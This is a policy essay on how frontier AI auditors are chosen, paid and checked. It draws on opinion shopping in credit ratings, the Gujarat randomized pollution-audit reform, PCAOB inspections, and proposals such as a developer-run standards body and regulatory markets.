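A vigilant payment works only if someone other than the developer hires the auditor, and someone finds out what the auditor missed. At present developers choose their own auditors, and if one overlooks a dangerous capability, usually nobody learns of it. Both problems are much older than AI. Finance offers a good theory of the first, and an experiment on Indian factories tested a remedy for both. (Calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

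### Four ways to hire an auditor

**The developer picks and pays the auditor.** This is the norm almost everywhere. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of no audit market that worked differently when they wrote *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The arrangement needs no law or public money and can start immediately. A developer also shares more with an auditor it trusts, as METR's growing access to Anthropic suggests.

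The drawback is that an auditor who wants to be rehired has to keep the client happy. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Frontier AI auditors are especially exposed to this pressure because they have few potential clients. If three auditors split six clients evenly, each client provides half of its auditor's income.

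**A regulator assigns an auditor from a pool.** The developer then can't dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report or hire one for being lenient. But the regulator has to test auditors' skill before admitting them to the pool. If half of them catch 60% of unsafe systems and the rest catch none, randomly assigned auditors will catch 30% of unsafe systems on average, and a conscientious developer would have done better by choosing its own auditor.

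Developers will also object to auditors who work for a rival. Letting developers reject one auditor would deal with real conflicts of interest, but some would use this right to avoid the toughest auditor in the pool, so they should at least have to publish a reason. Auditors also need weeks to learn how a frontier company works. When an audit requires that much learning, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the auditor for more than a year.

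**Every developer pays into a common fund**, which pays auditors enough to do the work properly. This stops cheap auditors from undercutting careful ones, and the fund can also pay for tests that all auditors use. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. However, a fund isn't enough if developers still choose their auditors, because they can pick the most lenient one at the same price. Developers also shouldn't control the fund's budget, because they could cut it after a harsh report.

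**Insurers require the audit.** An insurer loses money when an auditor misses a problem that leads to a claim, so it has reason to want a good auditor. Suppose a policy pays up to $500 million and the chance of a full claim is 2% a year. An auditor who prevents 60% of such claims saves the insurer an average of $6 million a year, well above the $2.5 million a capable audit might cost.

If a disaster would cost the world $1 trillion and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the same auditor saves the world an expected $600 million a year. It saves the insurer only $300,000 of that, because the policy still pays no more than $500 million. Insurers are therefore useful for ordinary failures but nearly useless for the catastrophes that most need auditing. Even for ordinary failures, a policy's coverage isn't always clear. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests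 to exclude AI risks, and to require developers who sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

For the few leading developers, the best combination is probably a compulsory fund and auditors assigned for two or three years from a small, tested pool. Insurers could add their own requirements.

### Opinion shopping

Opinion shopping means looking for an auditor who will give the answer the client wants. A company can ask several auditors and publish only the most favorable report, or hire one with a reputation for leniency.

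Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp explained in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) why choosing among ratings inflates the published ones more when the asset is complex. In their model, a company selling a financial asset can get several ratings and disclose only the most favourable. Every agency is honest, and its ratings are right on average. If the asset is simple, the agencies nearly agree, so the seller gains little by shopping around. If it is complex, their ratings differ more, and the highest may be far above the truth. More competition between agencies makes the bias worse because the seller has more ratings to choose from.

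The core of the argument also applies to AI. Suppose a developer with an unsafe system goes to another auditor whenever one objects, and publishes only a pass. If the auditors' errors are independent, the system stays blocked only if every auditor finds that it is unsafe.

| Detection rate of each auditor | One auditor | Best of two | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
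| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

When a system is easy to judge, an unsafe developer that fails one audit will pass a second one time in twenty. At a detection rate of 0.6, it will pass four times in ten. To keep the overall detection rate at 0.65, the deterrence threshold at the edge of the dilemma zone, each auditor would need a rate of 0.81 if developers can consult two auditors, and 0.87 if they can consult three. A growing market for auditors could therefore make audits weaker, unless developers lose the right to choose their auditor.

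Other parts of the argument apply less well to AI audits. A credit rating agency can rate a bond without seeing many secrets, but a frontier developer has to give each new auditor access to its models and staff, often just before a launch, so buying three full audits and hiding two would be slow and risky. Developers are more likely to shop before the audit starts, by choosing a lenient auditor or a narrow scope. The buyers in Skreta and Veldkamp's model also take the published rating at face value, whereas a government can ask how many auditors a developer consulted.

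When auditors all use the same methods, they tend to agree, so a developer gains less by shopping among them. In the earlier example of a shared blind spot, each auditor caught 40% of unsafe systems, and another 40% were invisible to all of them. If one auditor has caught a system, a second passes it only a third of the time, compared with 60% if their errors were independent. Common standards would therefore reduce shopping, but flaws that the standard tests can't find would stay hidden. A regulator could require a common set of tests and leave each auditor time to try tests of its own.

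Developers should have to register every audit before it begins, as medical researchers register trials, and publish at least the fact that it took place. This would be fairer than a flat ban on second opinions, since auditors do raise false alarms. A developer could still appeal against a wrong finding, but it couldn't hide the first report. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement for the same purpose. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and they want a cooling-off period for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction.

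In 2008, as Duflo and colleagues mention, New York's attorney general tried a smaller fix in finance by getting credit rating agencies to agree to be paid upfront. An agency that has already been paid loses less when the client dislikes the rating, although it may still lose the next contract.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company hires the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's high court set up a system of environmental audits in 1996. Under this system, highly polluting plants had to hire a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

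The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant science degrees, had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could keep the same client for no more than three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. A proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants that reported a price paid about 24,000 ($480) on average, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

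Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for the new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
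3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The colleges weren't allowed to audit this class of plant, so they weren't competing with the auditors for clients.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

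Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this could happen. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also often reported numbers just below the limit, which look realistic and attract no attention. The next table gives the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

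| Plants | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The 39% and 14% figures in the table also suggest that the new rules reduced false reporting without ending it. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from attracting firms that were more honest.

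About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the change in air pollution (0.05) was too small to distinguish from zero. This estimate of the average effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

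The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest, which were also the most likely to face serious sanctions. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour only where a serious sanction was likely to follow, much as the race model would predict. Cutting off a factory's electricity is a far stronger threat than a $1 million fine.

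Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but warn that both figures depend on strong assumptions. The study persuaded the regulator to change its rules. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new guidelines required random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator also adopted a predetermined fee. The experiment ran for only two years, so it is unclear whether the effects last. Duflo and colleagues point out that back-checkers might in time start colluding with auditors.

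### Which part of the package worked

The experiment doesn't show how much each part contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all the parts together. The sample was too small to test them separately.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts also depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep making up numbers. Back-checks do little if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency wins clients. Random assignment doesn't help if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. They cite a similar finding from a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

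Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, a year after the other changes. The timing suggests that the payments made auditors more honest, but something else could have changed between the two years. Back-checks may also have had their own effect. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant under the old rules became more accurate at other such plants, presumably because they realised they could be checked again.

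A government therefore can't safely copy only the cheapest part for AI audits, because a central fund without assigning auditors, or assigning auditors without back-checks, is untested.

### Why smoke is easier to audit than a model

Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution, but they often chose not to measure it or hid the result. The reform therefore improved reporting, whereas AI auditors have more trouble finding problems than reporting them.

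Suppose an AI auditor discovers 30% of serious problems and reports 70% of those. Its quality, the share of serious problems it both discovers and reports, is 0.21. A reform that removed 80% of the failures to report would raise reporting to 94% but quality only to 0.28. Doubling the share it discovers would raise quality to 0.42. Changing who hires the auditor helps with discovery only indirectly, by letting auditors charge enough to pay for skill.

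Back-checks are also harder to interpret for AI models than for factory emissions. Two competent people who measure emissions from the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers, which can be compared with a legal limit. Competent teams testing the same model can disagree because they used different prompts or tools, and there is no agreed limit to settle who is right. A back-check that contradicts an auditor may therefore show only that the task was difficult.

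Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. Frontier AI auditing has about six big clients, so a 20% back-check rate would mean roughly one back-check a year, and ranking three or four auditors by quartile would be meaningless.

Some parts of an AI audit do resemble measuring smoke, though, because they have right answers that a second team could check in days. These include whether the auditor tested the model that customers use, whether the safety filters ran, and whether the published test scores match the logs. One example is the bioweapon filters that were missing at Anthropic for 11 months. Discovering that a filter is off requires no new science, so back-checks should start with questions like these.

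### Finding out what the auditor missed

Taking back a payment after an auditor misses a problem requires evidence from a source other than the auditor's report, because a miss means the report was clean.

Bova's basic condition for a vigilant payment assumes that every miss comes to light. Suppose instead that a miss comes to light with chance m, that unskilled auditors catch nothing, and that their clients are unsafe. An unskilled auditor then keeps its payment g with probability 1 − m. A skilled auditor, whose clients are safe, keeps all of it but pays the cost gap of 1. Skill pays when

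g − 1 > (1 − m)g, or g > 1/m

With m = 0.2, the payment must exceed 5 units. At the earlier estimate of $2.3 million per unit, that is $11.5 million per client, or $69 million a year for six clients. The payment of 1.2 that Bova used would total about $17 million a year for the same six clients. If misses almost never come to light, no realistic payment is enough.

A fine can replace part of the payment, because deterrence depends on the total that a negligent auditor stands to lose. With a payment of 1.2 and m = 0.2, the fine would have to exceed 3.8, or about $8.7 million. This is cheaper for the government, but few small auditors could afford the fine.

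It is usually better to raise m. There are four main ways to find misses:

- **Back-checks** can reveal a miss before anyone gets hurt, but they need skilled people, who are scarce.
- **Incident reports** can show that an auditor overlooked something, but only after the flaw has done harm.
- **Whistleblowers** may know what the developer hid from the auditor. Their information can be excellent, but no government can count on someone coming forward, and what the auditor never had access to isn't always the auditor's fault.
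- **Government tests** can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and hacking that private auditors lack. They cover only some risks.

Combining several weak sources raises m, the chance that a given miss is revealed. If four sources independently reveal it with chances of 12%, 5%, 5% and 10%, m is about 0.29 and the payment needed falls to 3.5.

For back-checks, m is the share of clients checked multiplied by the chance that the back-checker finds the flaw. In the next table that chance is 60%, and each back-check costs $2.3 million.

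| Clients back-checked | m | Payment needed per client | Payment plus back-checks, per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in Gujarat | 0.12 | $19.2 million | $19.6 million |
| 50% | 0.30 | $7.7 million | $8.8 million |
| 100% | 0.60 | $3.8 million | $6.1 million |

Repeating 20% of audits made sense for hundreds of factories with reliable instruments. Unreliable AI tests are a reason to repeat every audit, and with only six developers, this would cost the government much less than it would for hundreds of factories. The main difficulty is finding enough skilled people for a second audit of each company.

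False alarms are a serious problem for this scheme. Suppose the government back-checks every client, and the back-checker finds real flaws at a rate q but also "finds" flaws in safe systems at a rate f. Skilled auditors then sometimes lose their payment for nothing, and the condition becomes

g > 1 / (q − f)

With q = 0.6 and f = 0.1, the payment has to exceed 2. With the human auditors' rates in the sabotage experiment (0.51 and 0.31), it has to exceed 5, even though every client gets a back-check. So the first auditor should be able to answer the accusation, and the government should take money back only when the back-checker can demonstrate the flaw.

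Gujarat's payment rule was gentler. It averaged errors over many readings, and the least accurate auditors still earned 78% of the flat fee. When the evidence used to check an auditor's work is noisy, it is probably better to adjust pay up or down than to take all of it back after one apparent miss.

Planting flaws avoids much of this uncertainty. Duflo and colleagues mention David Rahman's theoretical proposal, in which the employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. They didn't need to do this in Gujarat because pollution varied on its own and the colleges could measure it. An AI regulator can't measure danger so easily, but it can create a model with a known flaw. If an auditor's payment depended on finding a planted flaw, a skilled auditor would earn it 60% of the time and an unskilled one never, so any payment above 1.67 would make skill worthwhile, whatever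 the real developers were doing.

A developer that helped plant a flaw in its own system could tip off a friendly auditor. Having the regulator supply separate models would be safer, though the test would be somewhat less realistic.

### Inspecting the auditors

Accountants in the United States used to regulate themselves, largely by reviewing one another's firms. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. According to Duflo and colleagues, this private non-profit decides who may audit public companies, conducts investigations and sets fines. Congress still let companies hire their own auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but that proposal failed.

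PCAOB inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and read the working papers. Their most serious finding is that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The board reports that inspectors found this in about 40% of the audits they reviewed in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The four biggest firms had lower rates, at 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024.

These figures don't mean that 40% of company accounts are wrong, because inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits, and an auditor can reach the right answer on thin evidence. But accounting has had agreed standards, professional exams and legal liability for decades, and auditors still often fail to do enough work. A new field without any of these is very unlikely to do better. Without the inspections, nobody outside the firms would know about most of the failures.

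Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. This non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. They hope a private body could keep up with the technology better than a government agency. They also propose tiered accreditation with specialist endorsements, so an auditor might qualify to judge cybersecurity but not biology. They suggest that, in the meantime, AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of how good existing audits are, which would need no new law.

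Such a body could start by reading auditors' files, as the PCAOB does. An inspector doesn't need to know whether a model can help with cyberattacks to see that an auditor ruled it out after running only a few published tests. Reading files would quickly expose lazy auditors, but inspectors would also need back-checks and planted flaws to identify diligent auditors whose methods don't work.

Accreditation alone is weak evidence that an auditor is honest, since every auditor in the Gujarat experiment was certified, including those who falsified readings. The threat of losing a licence works only if someone is likely to catch the auditor's mistakes.

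### The 2026 dispute over auditor rules

The White House Accord sets no qualifications for the auditors that six companies are due to hire this month. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord also doesn't specify what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could fulfil the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. A company could even hire the firm that helped design its safety controls to audit them.

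Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their commercial ties, and independent review of their work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a tech auditor, adds that rules would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

Both have an interest in the outcome. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so a rule requiring accreditation would bring it customers and keep out some rivals. A rule that required experience in financial auditing but not in testing models could shut out the people with the most relevant skill. Desai does accept that technical evaluators and assurance professionals are both necessary, and that neither group is automatically qualified for everything. The complaint about undercutting is correct despite these interests, because it describes the adverse selection explained earlier.

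Some firms are already combining the two kinds of work. Desai reports that the American accountants' institute, AICPA, and a company called AIUC now offer a joint product that pairs a standard examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. That could suit businesses that buy AI agents, but it falls far short of judging whether an unreleased frontier model is dangerous.

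### A standards body run by the developers

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the big AI companies were working on their own standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had begun before Dario Amodei publicly called that month for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hope to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

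Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Its enforcement powers are still undefined.

The companies first wanted federal oversight. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of the same reporting, a draft executive order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia spoke out against new rules. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

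SAFA would be modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But brokers generally have to belong to FINRA by law, and the SEC supervises it. Without those two features, SAFA would be a voluntary association that a developer could leave when an audit went badly. Developers also couldn't choose an uncertified auditor, but they would run the body that decides who gets certified, so opinion shopping could continue through certification.

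The plan has some merit because the developers understand the technology better than anyone else and can start without waiting for Congress. Each developer in a race also benefits when its rivals have to meet strict standards. But all of them benefit from lenient standards if customers can't tell lenient from strict, and a group of three is small enough to agree on lenient ones.

Strict standards could also keep competitors out. 李 reports that some people in the industry worry SAFA would become a barrier to entry, especially for developers who release their models' weights. The planners don't expect SAFA to evaluate Meta or many developers of open models at first, but it could later include models above a capability threshold that it would set itself.

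SAFA's staffing also raises a question of independence. Its possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, although the organisers hadn't formally approached everyone on their list. She would be an obvious choice on merit, but if SAFA certifies auditors and METR applies, she couldn't reasonably take part in the decision on METR. Any such body will have this problem because the field has so few experts, so it needs rules for when members must step aside.

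### Anthropic's bill and its terms for evaluators

Licensing is also in dispute in Congress. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The FRONTIER Act would instead have the government license the verifiers.

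Leaving evaluators unlicensed is defensible, because a licensing office that knew little about AI might reward paperwork, and small research groups would find it harder to get a licence than big accounting firms would. But without licences to revoke, there must be another penalty for bad auditing, such as fines, public back-check results or the loss of assigned clients. Otherwise, a developer can hire whichever auditor it likes, and a weak auditor faces no penalty for missing a problem.

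Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questioned whether Anthropic's existing programme for outside evaluators would produce meaningful oversight. But the programme's terms on access and publication, described earlier, are unusually generous, and METR's public criticism of the company is good evidence that an auditor chosen by its client can still be honest.

Still, Anthropic chose the evaluators, and no rule would stop it from dropping one after a critical report. The arrangement depends on one company's goodwill and one auditor's character, neither of which a government can require of the other five signatories.

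All six developers could settle part of the argument this month by publishing their contracts with their auditors. Readers would then know who chose the auditor, what it earns, what it may publish, and whether the developer can end the contract over findings it dislikes.

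## Deciding how much auditing government should do itself

A government that doesn't trust developers to choose good auditors can test AI systems with its own staff. It can do all the auditing this way, as aviation regulators inspect aircraft designs. It can license private auditors and supervise them. Or it can divide the work, keeping some tests for itself and leaving the rest to private firms. (Calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

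Government auditors have no clients to please, and they can use secret information and legal powers. But governments hire slowly, pay engineers less than AI companies do, and cut budgets for reasons unrelated to risk.

### How nine other industries are audited

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes to see when governments do the auditing themselves. They started with US critical infrastructure sectors, kept those where companies file many patents, and picked a typical product or security system in each. They added the EU's audits of large online platforms, which have less of a US equivalent.

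They scored each regime as low, medium or high on seven factors, using a measurable stand-in for each. Four of the factors describe how much could go wrong and how hard it is to check:

- **Harm to outsiders:** how Britain's National Risk Register rates a relevant accident
- **Uncertainty:** how long the technical standards are, and how many are still being written
- **Cost of verification:** how invasive the tests have to be
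- **Secrecy:** the strictest classification of the information an auditor needs

The other three are how concentrated the market is, how much the necessary experts earn, and how many news stories mention the industry's risks. The table gives the scores for the first four factors, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The averages were calculated for this report.

| Regime | Harm | Uncertainty | Verification | Secrecy | Average |
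|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.50 |
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.50 |
| Medical software | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.00 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.75 |
| Radio devices | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.75 |
| Large online platforms | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Company accounts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
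| Credit ratings | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.50 |

Governments do more of the auditing near the top of the table. For aircraft, public bodies help write the tests, collect evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government judges the auditors.

Stein and colleagues explain this by the auditor's independence, which matters more when a missed problem could hurt many outsiders. It also matters more when there is no settled checklist, because an auditor who wants to be rehired has more room to be lenient, and when tests are expensive, because the auditor saves more by skipping them. Secrecy limits who may see the evidence. A large number of audits makes it harder for government to do the work itself, since it can inspect a few nuclear plants but not every new radio device.

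Cybersecurity at nuclear plants shows how the factors combine. The Risk Register rates a civil nuclear accident as catastrophic, though very unlikely. The standards run to more than 2,000 pages and most are finished, so uncertainty is medium. Auditors rely on inspections and simulations, which are moderately expensive, and they see information that would help a saboteur. Few companies run nuclear plants, and the public watches them closely. Everyone involved helps develop the audits, the government and the plants' own staff collect the evidence, and only the government judges it.

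The comparison records who does the auditing, not how well they do it. Stein and colleagues assume that a regime works better when its auditors suit the industry, but they don't test this against accidents or detection rates. Some of their proxy measures are also rough. The harm score for medical software comes from the risk of an accident involving dangerous goods, and radio devices get the top score for secrecy although private auditors test them. The pattern is a sensible starting point for AI, but with only nine cases it is weak evidence about which arrangement catches more problems.

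The paper's scores also can't settle how much auditing government should do for AI as a whole. Advanced AI averages between 1.7 and 2.86 across all seven factors. The bottom of that range is close to the score for credit ratings and the top is above the score for nuclear cybersecurity, so the answer has to depend on which risk the auditor is checking.

### Who should test for help with biological weapons

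Stein and colleagues turn their comparison into three steps. Suppose, for example, that a government wants to know whether a new model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon.

1. **How critical is the audit?** The possible harm is enormous, experts disagree about how much a model would add, and a good test needs specialists who work with the model for weeks. The results could themselves help an attacker. Scored like the industries above, this risk averages at least 2.75, higher than any of them. That calls for a government auditor or one the government appoints.
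2. **Who has the skills, staff and access, or could build them efficiently?** Only a few companies make frontier models, so the number of audits is small enough for a slow-moving public body. It needs biologists as well as machine learning engineers, and many of the best work elsewhere. It can give security clearances to outside experts, though.
3. **Which auditor fits both answers?** A government team with appointed specialists fits best. The developer can help run the tests, but it shouldn't judge the results.

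A private firm can do other parts of the same audit, such as running a published biology quiz, checking that the developer followed its own release procedure, or confirming that the safety filters are on. None of these tasks requires knowing which laboratory steps are hardest for a terrorist. The government should keep the job of judging whether the model's answers would get someone past those steps, because that does require knowing them.

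Stein and colleagues recommend much the same division for AI in general. They want public bodies directly involved in tests that concern critical risks, use sensitive information or need access to a model's workings. Private auditors under public supervision could do most governance and security audits and run standard benchmarks. Splitting the work this way is more convincing than giving it all to either side, because the reasons for public auditing apply strongly to some tests and hardly at all to others.

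### Why Bova's model favours private auditors

Bova's conclusion sounds quite different. In the race model, a government that audits developers directly does better than private auditors in the dilemma zone but worse elsewhere. Overall, private auditors do much better.

The comparison gives government and private auditors the same detection rate, 0.6. The government always audits at that rate, so no developer in the dilemma zone finds it worthwhile to be unsafe. Private auditors on vigilant incentives sometimes become complacent, and developers then become unsafe again. But where developers would be unsafe even under a skilled auditor, private auditors lose money by investing in skill, so they stop. The government keeps catching and slowing those developers, even where society would benefit from faster development.

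The table shows how large these effects are in two earlier examples, the main example in the dilemma zone (1.5 times the speed, a 60% risk of disaster) and the language-model example outside it (four times the speed, a 50% risk). It gives each developer's average payoff, on the scale where two safe developers earn 0.5 each. For the dilemma zone, it uses the simplified estimate that developers under private auditors are unsafe 34% of the time.

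| Example | No audits | Government audits | Private auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma zone | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Society prefers speed | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Government auditing gains 0.07 over private auditing in the dilemma zone and loses 0.30 outside it. If these were the only two possibilities, a government would have to be about 80% sure it was in the dilemma zone for government auditing to be the better choice.

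This result depends heavily on the assumption that the government can't change its mind, whereas a real regulator can drop an audit that turns out to be pointless. Suppose the two examples are equally likely, and the government stops auditing whenever it thinks society would gain from speed. It then does better than private auditors if its judgement is right more than about 86% of the time. That is a demanding standard for a new technology, but the government is still in a far better position than if it could never adjust.

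A real government may also cut its auditors' budget after a few years without incident, which would cause the same relapse as complacent private auditors. Bova's model rules this out by assuming that the government never loses interest in the dilemma zone.

The assumption of equal skill matters even more. Developers in the dilemma-zone example become safe once the detection rate passes 41%. If private auditors catch 60% of unsafe developers and the government catches 30%, only the private auditors deter anyone, and the reverse is true if the figures are swapped. The government probably has the advantage on biological weapons because of its secret knowledge, but an organisation like METR may well be better at judging whether a model is hiding its abilities.

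Private auditors' tendency to give up also becomes a weakness when a disaster would greatly harm outsiders. In the language-model example, a government auditor with a detection rate of 0.6 wouldn't deter developers either, but it would keep catching 60% of the unsafe ones. So Bova's main argument against direct auditing mostly doesn't apply to the catastrophes that people worry about most.

Bova calls private auditors and the state complements, because the government has to monitor AI companies itself to find out what the auditors missed.

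### Regulatory markets

The most developed plan for private auditing, in Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2026), goes beyond hiring auditors and would let private organisations do much of the regulating. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. They first set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), and the 2023 version of Bova's model was an attempt to analyse it.

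The government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, and every company in the industry must hire one. The private regulator chooses how to reach the target. It might write rules, inspect the company's data or build software that monitors its products, and the government could authorise it to collect fines. A private regulator can lose its licence if its clients miss the target.

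Hadfield and Clark think a regulatory market would solve two problems. Governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and industry bodies that have the skill don't answer to voters. In a regulatory market, elected governments set the goals, and private regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting them. The prospect of profit should also attract engineers and investors who would never join a government agency.

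The plan could also make it easier to sell AI in several countries. Each country would set its own goals and license the regulators it trusted. A developer could then choose one regulator with licences in all its main markets, and the countries wouldn't have to agree on common rules.

Hadfield and Clark suggest that the government set a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which would attack the developer's models to see whether they can be made to help with biological weapons. An expert group would license a company if its work "warrants high confidence that a model is not vulnerable" to such attacks. The group would decide what counts as high confidence and revise the standard as it learned more.

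This example shows the plan's main weakness. A government can count car accidents to see which private regulator's clients have too many, but it can't wait for biological attacks to make the same comparison. The expert group has to judge how good the red-teaming was instead, which takes much of the skill that private regulators were supposed to supply.

That weakness makes private regulators more likely to compete by being lenient, since developers would be allowed to choose their regulator and switch to another. Hadfield and Clark reply that regulators would compete only on cost and efficiency, because all of them would have to meet the government's target to keep their licences. That works if the government can tell when a regulator falls short. If it can't, regulators can easily win clients by being lenient, and developers can switch to whichever regulator will give them a favourable opinion.

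Private regulators could also be captured, meaning they start serving the companies they are supposed to control. Hadfield and Clark point out that this happens to government agencies too, through lobbying, shared professional networks and dependence on industry's information. They expect rival regulators to report each other for cheating, and they note that a government could watch five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies. But frontier AI has only about six leading developers, so supervising five regulators instead of the developers themselves would save a government almost no work.

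The small number of developers also weakens competition between regulators. Hadfield and Clark accept that a market with only two or three companies to regulate couldn't sustain several regulators, and a market with six is only slightly better. Limits on market share would keep a single regulator from taking over, but they wouldn't create more clients. Regulatory markets seem much better suited to the thousands of businesses that use AI in banking, hiring or transport than to the few that build frontier models.

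Two earlier failures show the risk of delegating oversight without supervising it closely. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. Before the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, the American aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems, and the regulator's oversight was badly underfunded. Aviation is near the top of Stein's table, so even a regime with a lot of public auditing can fail if the government underfunds it.

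Hadfield and Clark conclude that delegation needs well-funded supervision, and acknowledge that their plan can't make up for a lack of political will. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, written with Freedman, Hadfield again accepts that private governance can't do everything government can.

American lawmakers are already trying versions of the idea. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a Connecticut law, passed in spring 2026, that lets the state approve up to five private verifiers in a multi-year pilot. Their certificate would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model. A California bill to shield certified developers from lawsuits failed. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier.

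LawAI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers under these plans. It prefers compulsory liability insurance, which has the limits described earlier. Assigning the verifiers, as Gujarat did with its auditors, would fix this more directly.

### What government evaluators can do today

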